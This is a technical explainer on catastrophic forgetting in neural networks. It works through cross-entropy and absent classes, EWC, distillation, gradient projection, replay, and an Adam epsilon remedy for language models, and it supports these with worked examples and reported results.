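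The center loss is the only one of the four that contains softmax cross-entropy, so its poor result fits the suspicion that cross-entropy adds to forgetting. On MNIST with an EWC penalty, it retained on average 24 per cent of the search precision of a network trained on all the data, compared with 39 to 53 per cent for the other losses. With iCaRL, which combines stored images with distillation, it retained 86 per cent, compared with 78 to 88 per cent for the others. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than the others even with iCaRL. But Huo and van Zyl did not test plain cross-entropy, and the center loss also pulls examples towards their class averages, which could be responsible instead.

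### Squared error and absent classes

If competition in the softmax were the root cause of forgetting, squared error, which needs no softmax, should cause much less of it. Squared error is a realistic alternative, since *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) found that it matched or beat cross-entropy on 22 of 28 classification tasks in ordinary training on all the data at once. The 1989 arithmetic network forgot catastrophically without a softmax, but it had no absent classes.

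Applied directly to the logits, squared error is

$$L = \tfrac12\sum_k (z_k - y_k)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = z_k - y_k$$

With squared error, the target for an absent class is always 0, so the gradient on its logit is the logit itself. Training lowers a positive logit, raises a negative one, and stops at zero, whereas cross-entropy always lowers the logit.

Suppose a network trained with squared error gives an old cat picture logits of 1 for cat, 0 for dog and 0 for fox. It gives its first fox picture logits of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, in the same order. As before, both representations have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8. With the body fixed, training moves the fox picture's logits to 0, 0 and 1. The old cat picture's logits change by 0.8 times as much, to 0.52 for cat, −0.16 for dog and 0.8 for fox. The network now classifies the old cat picture as a fox, as the cross-entropy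 network did.

Masip and colleagues compared the effects of the two losses on the body of the network in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. They derived how a training step on new classes changes a feature's direction in the representation when old and new classes share an output layer. For each absent class $c$, the step subtracts a multiple of that class's weight vector $w_c$ from the feature's vector:

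$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_B[z_c f_i]\,w_c \;\;\text{(squared error)}, \qquad \eta\,\mathbb{E}_B[p_c f_i]\,w_c \;\;\text{(cross-entropy)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the new picture, and the average is over the new data. If the old logit is positive, both losses lower the old class's weights on features found in the new pictures. Squared error lowers them in proportion to the logit, and cross-entropy in proportion to the probability.

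This difference can favour cross-entropy. Suppose a fox picture has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 5 for fox. Squared error pushes the cat logit down with a strength of 2, while cross-entropy does so with a strength of only about 0.05, the probability it gives cat. Masip and colleagues therefore suggest that cross-entropy may cause less forgetting if the representation separates the classes well and the network is confident about the new ones.

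Confidence is the more important condition. The derivation also treats having the new pictures' features at right angles to the old classes' weights as enough, but this alone does not favour cross-entropy. It makes the old logits zero, so squared error does not push on those classes at all. If the fox logit is also zero, cross-entropy gives each of the three classes a probability of one third and pushes the old ones down. Cross-entropy becomes the gentler loss only after the fox logit has risen well above the others, and much of its damage happens before then.

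The difference may be smaller in practice than in the example, because a network trained towards targets of 0 and 1 will rarely give an old class a logit as high as 2. Masip and colleagues did not test their prediction experimentally.

### Comparing losses at equal accuracy on new classes

Some losses also learn more slowly than others, which can make them look more stable than they are. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) analyses a variant of squared error that uses the softmax probabilities instead of the logits. In a simplified, symmetric model, the equation for learning a class has an extra factor compared with cross-entropy:

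$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $p$ is the probability of the correct class. With 100 classes and equal probabilities at the start, the factor is 0.01, so learning begins a hundred times more slowly. A fair test should therefore compare losses at equal accuracy on the new classes.

Harun and Kanan (2025), in *A Good Start Matters*, provide one such comparison by coincidence. They started with a network pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and taught it 365 kinds of places in five tasks. The body stayed frozen, and half of every batch came from old data. Besides cross-entropy and squared error, they tried squentropy, a loss from *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) that adds the average squared logit of the wrong classes to cross-entropy:

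$$L = -\log p_y + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y} z_k^2$$

The researchers mainly studied how to set the output weights of new classes before training. With random starting weights, squentropy's accuracy was three points higher than cross-entropy's on new classes and two points lower on old ones, so it might have forgotten more only because it learned more. When the researchers instead calculated the starting weights from the new pictures' features, the two losses gave identical accuracy on new classes. The reported accuracies are averages over repeated tests during training.

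| Loss | New classes | Old classes | ImageNet classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.28% | 65.91% | 75.52% |
| Squentropy | 57.28% | 63.77% | 74.63% |
| Squared error | 53.26% | 59.41% | 71.45% |

At equal accuracy on new classes, cross-entropy was 2.1 points better than the contrastive loss on old ones. Squared error did worse on both old and new classes, so better learning of the new classes does not explain its lower accuracy on the old ones. It started with almost the same ImageNet accuracy as cross-entropy (77.72 per cent against 78.23), but its average during training was 6.3 points below its starting level, compared with 2.7 points for cross-entropy. The three losses ranked in the same order when Harun and Kanan also trained low-rank corrections to the top layers.

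These results contradict the idea that replacing cross-entropy is enough to reduce forgetting, but the experiment favoured cross-entropy in one respect. The network learned its features through pretraining with cross-entropy, and Harun and Kanan adapted only the output layer to squared error before the new tasks began. Squared error also needs careful scaling when there are many classes, and they acknowledge that the best settings are unknown. Because the network could replay up to 192,000 stored images, old classes were never absent from training, so the experiment does not show how the losses compare without replay.

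They did not test the contrastive loss. Nobody seems to have compared it with cross-entropy at equal accuracy on new classes, using the same training schedule and the same fresh classifier for both networks.

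## Weight penalties, distillation and replay

A network that trains on old and new data together minimises $L_A + L_B$, the loss on the old data plus the loss on the new. In continual learning most or all of the old data are missing, so the most direct remedies for forgetting use a substitute for $L_A$. They leave $L_B$, usually cross-entropy, unchanged.

| Method | What it adds to training | What it assumes |
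|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | A penalty for moving weights that the old answers depend on | The old loss is roughly quadratic around the old weights |
| Learning without Forgetting | A penalty for changing the old model's outputs on new inputs | New inputs resemble old ones |
| Gradient projection | A filter that removes the directions the old task uses from each update | Those directions stay the same and leave room for the new task |
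| Replay | Old examples, stored or generated | The examples represent the old data well |

### A spring on every weight

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It minimises

$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

where $w_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the old task. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value. The number $F_i$ sets the stiffness of the spring, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

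The penalty approximates the rise in the old task's loss. If training on that task had converged, the rise near the old weights is half the squared weight change, weighted by the curvature of the loss. The curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a million weights, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. It then replaces these second derivatives with the Fisher information, which is close to them near a good minimum, is never negative and requires only first derivatives.

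Kirkpatrick and colleagues reach the same penalty through Bayes' rule. Up to a constant, the log-probability of the weights given all the data is

$$\log p(D_B \mid w) + \log p(w \mid D_A)$$

The first term is the negative of the loss on the new data, and the second contains all the information from the old data. A Gaussian centred on the old weights approximates $p(w \mid D_A)$, and the Gaussian's negative logarithm is the quadratic penalty.

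In the two-weight model described earlier, the old task depends only on the first weight, so $F = (1, 0)$. Ordinary training on the new example lowered the old prediction from 1 to 0.64. With the EWC penalty, the minimum is at $(1, -0.75)$ for any positive $\lambda$, and these weights solve both tasks. A penalty that is equally strong on both weights does worse. With $\lambda = 1$, its minimum is at $(0.82, -0.24)$, where the old prediction has fallen to 0.82 and the new one is 0.3 instead of 0.

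The diagonal is less accurate when the old answers depend on combinations of weights. Suppose the old input is $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead. Raising the first weight by 0.8 and lowering the second by 0.6 leaves the old prediction unchanged, but EWC still penalises it. A change of $(0.6, 0.8)$ does the most harm for its length, but its penalty is only 54 per cent of what the full matrix would give. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the diagonal with a matrix that records a single direction in full. Such a matrix would be exact in this example, which has one old input.

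### What the Fisher weights measure

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the definition as

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

For each old input $x$, the label $y$ is sampled from the network's own predictions. The derivative is the rate at which that label's log-probability changes as weight $i$ changes, and $F_i$ is the average of the squared derivative. A weight therefore has a high $F_i$ if a small change to it would noticeably alter the network's predictions on old inputs.

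For an output weight that connects feature $h_j$ to class $k$, the softmax gradient gives

$$F = \mathbb{E}_A\bigl[p_k(1-p_k)\,h_j^2\bigr]$$

The factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ is 0.25 when the network gives class $k$ a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. The more confident the network's old predictions are, the weaker the penalty on changing its output weights. A weak penalty is appropriate for tiny changes, which barely affect a confident prediction, but larger changes can still overturn it.

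The original paper did not explain how to calculate $F_i$, so programmers have done it in different ways. van de Ven compared several of these methods on Split CIFAR-10 in the task-incremental setting, using the best $\lambda$ for each.

| How the Fisher weights were calculated | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No EWC | 69.53% | 627 s |
| Every label, all old examples | 84.91% | 972 s |
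| Every label, 500 old examples | 84.57% | 668 s |
| One label drawn from the predictions | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Correct label only | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Correct label only, gradients added up in batches | 83.38% | 667 s |

On Split MNIST, EWC raised accuracy from 85.41 to about 99 per cent with every method of calculation.

van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, on fewer examples if time is short. The case for it is modest, because the versions differ by at most 1.6 points and each figure has a standard error of about 0.7. The choice matters more for $\lambda$. Popular software libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so a gradient of +1 on one example cancels a gradient of −1 on another. The best $\lambda$ for this version on Split MNIST was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from a paper with different code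 may therefore find that EWC hardly works.

### Scrambled and rotated digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of the digits differently. Without a penalty, the network forgot the first task as it learned later ones. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned three tasks in turn and stayed accurate on all of them, and over longer sequences its error grew only modestly.

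They also trained a game-playing network on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The network learned to play several games with EWC. Without it, the total stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. The setup also included other aids, such as a separate short-term store of recent play and a few reserved weights for each game.

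In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, which has the same title as the original paper, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the main result on digits, but not at its full strength. They compared EWC with plain training on permuted digits and on digits rotated by different angles. EWC preserved the first task better but sometimes did slightly worse on later ones. Over ten rotated tasks it also improved overall accuracy, but over ten permuted tasks it was clearly better only on the first.

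Loke and colleagues did not reach the accuracy of the original paper. They suggest that differences in settings, network design or computing power may be responsible, or possibly undisclosed training tricks. The stopping rule also affects the comparison. When they stopped training on each task once the error across all tasks so far began to rise, most tasks got only about two passes through their data. Forgetting, rather than overfitting, triggered the rule, so it hid some of the damage that longer training would have done. The rule also requires data from earlier tasks.

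All these digit experiments use the same ten classes throughout. A scrambled 3 is still labelled 3, so no class is ever absent. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that even tasks with very different permutations shared many of the important weights near the output, which they attribute to the shared labels.

### Matching the old outputs on new inputs

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem introduced in 2016, protects the network's outputs instead of its weights. Before training on the new task, it saves a copy of the network. It then shows each new input to both networks and penalises any difference between their predictions for the old classes. In its simplest form the objective is

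$$L_B(w) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\|\,p(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Earlier comparisons used this form of distillation. If the saved copy gives a fox picture a logit of 2 for cat and 1 for dog, the probabilities between those two classes are 0.73 and 0.27. The network has to keep producing the same proportions while it learns to classify the picture as a fox, so it can't simply discard the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

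For a network that had converged on the old task, forgetting equals the average KL divergence between its original and current outputs on old inputs. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) measures that divergence on new inputs because the old ones are unavailable. New photographs of foxes can stand in reasonably well for old photographs of cats, but they would constrain the network's outputs on handwritten digits much less.

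### Removing part of each update

Gradient projection works on the update itself. After each task, it records the directions in weight space that affect the old answers. Write these as the columns of a matrix $U$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The method then replaces the new gradient $g$ with

$$g - U U^\top g$$

In the two-weight model, the old task uses only the direction $(1, 0)$. The new gradient is a multiple of $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the projection sets its first entry to zero. Training therefore changes only the second weight and arrives at $(1, -0.75)$, the same solution as EWC. A strong enough gradient from the new task can overcome EWC's penalty, but the projection blocks all movement along the recorded directions.

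That strictness is a drawback when the tasks conflict, as in Störk's test, and the recorded directions go out of date as a deep network trains. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory is less strict. It recalculates the old gradients from stored examples and changes an update only if the update would raise the loss on those examples.

### Old pictures and new classes

The results are much worse when old classes are absent and the network has to choose among all the classes. Li and colleagues tested this class-incremental setting without stored data, comparing EWC and LwF with a classifier that had no protection from forgetting.

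| Method | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.90% | 17.26% | 19.06% | 8.18% |
| EWC | 20.01% | 25.04% | 18.99% | 8.20% |
| LwF | 23.85% | 22.64% | 19.20% | 10.71% |

On Split MNIST, EWC raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points over training with no protection against forgetting, and LwF raised it by four points. Yet EWC reached 99 per cent on the same images in van de Ven's task-incremental test. Permuted MNIST shows a similar contrast. Li and colleagues gave each permutation its own ten classes, so the network had to choose among 100 classes, and EWC scored only 25 per cent.

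The old loss contains a comparison that the EWC penalty leaves out. Once a network for cats and dogs has a fox class, its loss on an old cat picture is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_{\text{cat}}}}{e^{z_{\text{cat}}}+e^{z_{\text{dog}}}+e^{z_{\text{fox}}}}$$

This loss rises if the network gives the cat picture a high fox logit. But if the fox unit did not exist when EWC calculated its Fisher weights, EWC puts no penalty on changing the unit's weights. If the unit was there from the start, the penalty is very weak, because the network had already learned to give fox a probability close to zero on old pictures.

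For example, suppose the cat picture has logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The Fisher weight for the fox unit's bias is then about 0.017. If training on foxes raises that bias by 6, the network calls the cat a fox, and the loss on the picture rises by 2.07. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for this change is only 0.30. This mismatch comes from the Gaussian approximation, not from Bayes' rule. The approximation discards most of the comparison between classes, which the exact $p(w \mid D_A)$ would include in full.

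Even keeping the old weights fixed would not be enough to prevent forgetting. *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (2019) makes this argument with a linear classifier whose first task has two points, $(-1, 1)$ in class 0 and $(1, 1)$ in class 1. The weight vectors $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ classify both correctly. Suppose the second task has $(1, -1)$ in class 2 and $(-1, -1)$ in class 3, and training gives these classes the weights $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$. The classifier now solves each task separately, and the old weights have not changed. But when all four classes compete, the old point $(1, 1)$ scores 1 for its own class and 2 for class 2, so the classifier assigns it to class 2. It likewise assigns the other old point to class 3.

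The second coordinate would separate the tasks, because it is 1 for every old point and −1 for every new one. It is constant within each task, so it does not help distinguish that task's two classes. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* makes the same point about Split MNIST and suggests that class-incremental learning might require replay.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) also doesn't train the network to compare old classes with new ones, because its penalty covers only the old classes. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) did help on CIFAR-10 when Li and colleagues also changed the softmax, so protecting the weights has some value even for this problem.

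### The cost of a stiffer penalty

A larger $\lambda$ protects the old task better but makes the new one harder to learn. In the ImageNet experiment from *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, accuracy on the new task, indoor scenes, fell from 56.9 per cent without a penalty to 52.5 per cent with EWC at $\lambda = 500$ and 42.1 per cent at $\lambda = 8{,}000$. The largest penalty would still have ranked first on forgetting alone.

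Quadratic weight penalties tend to restrict new learning more as the number of tasks grows. The sum of two quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty, so each finished task adds its Fisher weights to those already there. The penalty on changing the network's parameters can only get stronger unless the method deliberately discounts older tasks.

### Old examples as an estimate of the old loss

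Replay estimates the old loss from $m$ old examples:

$$L_A(w) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log p(y_j \mid x_j)$$

The network calculates these probabilities with its current weights and all its current classes, so the estimate includes the comparison that the penalties omit. If the cat picture from the earlier example were in the store, its loss after the fox bias rose would be 2.13. The gradient would push the fox logit down with strength 0.88, close to the maximum of 1. This explains why Li and colleagues' plain classifier reached 90.65 per cent on Split MNIST with replay.

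A small store can make the estimate inaccurate. It may miss unusual examples, and a network that trains repeatedly on the same few pictures can memorise them, which makes the estimated loss too low. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also objected that the store must grow in proportion to the number of tasks. This growth is a more serious problem when each task needs many examples.

Recent experiments with language models suggest that replaying a few examples can help a lot. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, on sequences of language tasks with about 1,000 training examples each. The replay methods could store 2 per cent of each task's examples, or roughly 20. The table gives the average final score, with backward transfer in brackets.

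| Benchmark | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | O-LoRA | Mixed replay | FOREVER | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 classification tasks | 47.2 (−12.6) | 51.0 (−10.3) | 59.4 (−7.9) | 65.8 (−8.0) | 72.9 (−4.7) | 77.4 |
| 15-task sequence | 36.0 (−17.5) | 44.8 (−13.8) | 54.1 (−12.4) | 65.1 (−11.4) | 69.4 (−5.0) | 77.8 |
| 15 text-generation tasks | 8.2 (−27.4) | 32.9 (−18.6) | 23.7 (−17.5) | 34.6 (−14.1) | 42.1 (−2.9) | 48.2 |

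O-LoRA, a method related to gradient projection, keeps each task's low-rank weight changes at right angles to those of earlier tasks. It beat EWC on the first two benchmarks but scored lower on the third. Simple replay scored higher than both on all three, but led EWC by less than two points on the text-generation tasks. Those tasks come with written instructions, which may remove the need to infer which task an input belongs to, the step at which EWC fails in image classifiers.

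Feng and colleagues' method, FOREVER, replays old examples at growing intervals, modelled on how people forget. It measures the intervals by how far the weights have moved instead of by training steps. During replay it also penalises distance from the old weights, more strongly when the weights are changing fast. Its lead over simple replay therefore reflects both better timing and the weight penalty.

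### Replay without stored data

A language model can generate its own replay data because it has learned to produce text like its training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) froze a copy of a model before fine-tuning, sampled text from the copy, and trained the model on that text alongside the new data. By default, each replay batch was a quarter the size of the new-data batch.

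In a small test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each old task collapsed as the model learned the next. Self-generated replay eliminated the forgetting without any stored examples.

They compared two losses for the replayed text. One was ordinary next-token prediction, which is cross-entropy with the next token as the correct class. The other was the KL divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and the current model's. On text sampled from the frozen copy, the two have the same average gradient, because

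$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{old}}}[\log p_{\text{old}}] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{old}}}[\log p]$$

and the first term does not depend on the current weights. The KL version is less noisy, though. Before fine-tuning has changed anything, its gradient is exactly zero, while next-token prediction still pushes the model towards whichever tokens the sample happens to contain.

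Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The model forgot least when fine-tuned using replay with the KL loss, whether the replayed text was real or self-generated, and it forgot only slightly more with next-token replay. With LoRA, it learned less mathematics than with full fine-tuning and also forgot more, so learning less does not necessarily mean forgetting less.

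The difference between the losses was larger in a model trained to follow instructions. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Meta has not published the model's pretraining data, so the researchers had the model generate text from only the marker that opens a document. They also tried substituting text from the training data of a different model, OLMo 3. They measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

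With the KL loss, both kinds of text prevented almost all the forgetting. Next-token prediction on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because it trained the model on a second new body of text, whereas the KL loss only penalized changes to the model's existing predictions on that text.

All these experiments used ordinary softmax cross-entropy as the loss on the new data. Training with cross-entropy therefore need not cause severe forgetting, as long as another term preserves the old predictions.

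### When there is no room left

Replay works less well if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models of 6 million parameters on a mixture of English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish with KL replay. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English.

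Marek and colleagues found that a stronger replay penalty did not remove the conflict between learning Spanish and retaining earlier learning. With a weak penalty, every model they tried reached a set level of Spanish but forgot severely. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models still had not reached that level after 100 passes through the data. Larger models pretrained to the same loss forgot less. Marek and colleagues used model size and length of training as stand-ins for spare capacity, which they did not measure directly.

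When capacity is not the limit, replay eases a different trade-off, between training speed and forgetting. Lowering the learning rate in fine-tuning reduces forgetting, but with diminishing returns, and halving an already low rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed. With replay, the small models could train at a high learning rate and reach the same level of Spanish much sooner, without the forgetting that such a rate normally causes.

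Replay can also help a model learn more from the same amount of new data, according to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026). A weight penalty, by contrast, can protect the old task only by restricting how the network learns the new one. However, most of the models Marek and colleagues studied were small, and nearly all learned only one new task. Their results do not show how well self-generated replay works over a long sequence of tasks, where errors in the generated text could accumulate.

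### A claimed cure

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the right algorithm would solve catastrophic forgetting, which he calls "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode from August 2026. He proposes giving every weight its own step size and having the network learn those step sizes, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The algorithm would also keep introducing units with fresh random weights, as in continual backprop, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024.

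Sutton cites no experiment on forgetting in the interview. The *Nature* paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, is about networks that become worse at learning new tasks, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. In the next couple of years, Sutton hopes to build a system that combines both ideas. Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab with him, adds that developers could not apply the method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

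Tiny step sizes on important weights would protect them much as EWC does. Bayesian gradient descent already sets each weight's step size according to the uncertainty in its value. In Li and colleagues' class-incremental tests, it scored 84.78 per cent on permuted MNIST, far above EWC, but only 19.64 per cent on Split MNIST, slightly below using no protection at all. Learned step sizes might do better, but they control only how far each weight moves and provide no information about how a new class differs from an old one that is no longer in the training data.

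## Language models and the tokens missing from new text

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are the tokens (words or parts of words) in a fixed vocabulary, and the correct class is the next token in the text. Each token has a weight vector in the output layer, called its output vector.

When a language model trains on a new language or subject, many tokens are never the correct next token, so they are like absent classes. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 40 million tokens of Korean text. Of the 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary, 85,143 were never the correct next token. In held-out English, code and mathematics, 61 per cent of the correct next tokens had occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the Korean text.

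Han and colleagues trace much of the forgetting caused by training on new text to the output vectors of tokens missing from that text. They say the softmax determines which vectors drift and the optimiser determines how far.

### How Adam enlarges a small push

As with absent image classes, the softmax gradient lowers a missing token's logit at every step, in proportion to the token's probability. In the middle of a Korean sentence, the model already gives most English words a tiny probability, so the gradient is tiny too, and plain gradient descent would hardly change their output vectors.

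Most language models train with Adam, which gives every weight its own step size:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, so $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is the gradient's typical size. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and is normally $10^{-8}$. If a weight receives the same gradient $g$ at every step, then $\hat m = g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} = |g|$, and the size of the step is

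$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

The table compares two such weights, with steps given as multiples of the learning rate $\eta$.

| Gradient | Plain gradient descent | Adam, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | Adam, $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.001 | 0.99999 | 0.909 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.0000001 | 0.909 | 0.001 |

One gradient is 10,000 times the other, but with the usual $\epsilon$, Adam's steps for the two weights differ by only about 10%. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ barely changes the step for the weight with the large gradient but shrinks the other step almost to zero.

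The small gradient has this effect only if it keeps the same sign. If it alternated between $+10^{-7}$ and $-10^{-7}$, $\hat m$ would stay near zero and the weight would barely move. A missing token is pushed in only one direction because it is never the correct answer, while a token that is sometimes correct is pushed in both. Han and colleagues tracked the weights of three models for 120 steps. For the weights with the smallest gradients, the distance between start and end points was 67 to 90 per cent of the total distance travelled, compared with 25 to 43 per cent for those with the largest gradients. The measurement pooled all the layers, so it does not isolate the output vectors.

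*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about pretraining. The softmax gradients for the output vectors add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the vectors' average unchanged. Adam divides each token's gradient by a different number, which is smaller for rarer tokens, so the changes no longer cancel and the average drifts. In a model with 125 million parameters, the average vector grew to 82 per cent of the typical vector's length. When Adam used the same $\hat v$, and so the same divisor, for every token, it reached only 3 per cent. This supports the mechanism, although the experiment was about the quality of the vectors, not forgetting.

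Adam's rescaling also makes it useful for language. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, using a simple quadratic loss for each token. If a token makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, plain gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the error on it by $1-\alpha\pi$ at each step. With $\alpha = 1$, 100 steps almost eliminate the error for a token that makes up a tenth of the data, but remove only 1 per cent of it for one that makes up a ten-thousandth. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on rare tokens, while Adam made progress on tokens of every frequency. The rescaling that lets a model learn rare words in pretraining therefore also pushes down the probability of words missing from later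 training text.

### Freezing one group of weights at a time

To find out which changes cause forgetting, Han and colleagues trained each model normally on Korean and recorded $\sqrt{\hat v}$ for every weight. They then repeated the training with one group of weights held at their pretrained values. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on held-out English and code, and learning as the fall in loss on Korean.

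The most informative group was the output weights with the smallest typical gradients, below $10^{-6}$, which made up roughly three quarters or more of the output layer. In ordinary training, the output vectors of missing tokens moved 2.5 to 4 times as far as those of common tokens, so the weights with the smallest gradients were not the ones that moved least.

The table shows how much of the forgetting each freeze removed, with the change in learning in brackets.

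| Model | Output weights with the smallest gradients | Same number of body weights | Body weights with larger gradients ($10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4% (+5.2%) | 11.2% (+7.5%) | 56.3% (−40.7%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% (+2.0%) | 0.4% (+0.2%) | 43.8% (−23.8%) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0% (+0.1%) | 2.9% (−0.4%) | 57.0% (−13.5%) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% (+1.6%) | 4.4% (−0.4%) | 25.5% (−1.0%) |
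| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0% (+4.4%) | 12.3% (−9.4%) | 26.8% (−36.3%) |

Freezing the output weights removed 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting without harming learning. Freezing the same number of body weights reduced forgetting much less, so the number of frozen weights does not explain the result. In the four models that keep separate input and output vectors, freezing the input vectors with the smallest gradients changed forgetting by at most 1.5 per cent. A missing token's input vector gets no gradient because the token never appears in the input.

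The last column qualifies the claim in the paper's subtitle that forgetting "lives in" these output vectors. In three of the five models, freezing body weights with larger gradients removed more forgetting, but it usually also blocked much of the learning, whereas freezing the output vectors did not block learning.

The choice of which output vectors to freeze mainly affected learning. In a test on Qwen that also replayed a little old text, Han and colleagues froze 96.6 per cent of the output vectors. Freezing a random selection removed 66.4 per cent of the forgetting and 4.4 per cent of the learning. Freezing the vectors for the tokens rarest in the new text removed 68.2 per cent of the forgetting and only 0.2 per cent of the learning.

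### A larger ε for the output layer

Han and colleagues' remedy is to raise $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ in the output layer only. The median $\sqrt{\hat v}$ in that layer was below $10^{-7}$, so a typical weight's step shrinks to less than a thousandth of its size. The vectors of common tokens have larger gradients, so training can still change them. The method requires no old data or list of missing tokens.

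| Model | Forgetting, ordinary training (nats) | With larger ε | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% | +10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% | +5.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% | +0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% | +2.2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% | +1.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% | +0.8% |
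| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% | +1.1% |

Freezing the output vectors of all tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences worked about as well, as did updating a vector only when its token appeared in the current batch. The benefit therefore comes from keeping the missing tokens' vectors fixed, and $\epsilon$ is a convenient way to do that.

The range of 39.4 to 67.9 per cent slightly overstates the method's benefit because it includes only three training runs of Pythia-410M, each with a different random seed. Over six runs, the average reduction for that model was 32.7 per cent, and average learning fell by 7 per cent instead of rising. Two of the six runs recovered little and also learned less Korean.

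The benefit of the larger $\epsilon$ also depends on a sensible learning rate. At a rate of $10^{-3}$, it removed only 6.7 per cent of the forgetting in Pythia-1.4B and 8.8 per cent in Pythia-410M. Han and colleagues left an eighth model, Pythia-160M, out of the range because it collapsed under ordinary training at the rate that was otherwise best for learning. At a lower rate, the larger $\epsilon$ removed 73.2 per cent of that model's forgetting.

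The two largest models forgot little, but they had seen few new tokens for their size. When Han and colleagues continued training Pythia-6.9B from 40 million to 160 million tokens, forgetting grew from 0.238 to 0.305 nats, and the share of it that the larger $\epsilon$ removed rose from 54 to 62 per cent.

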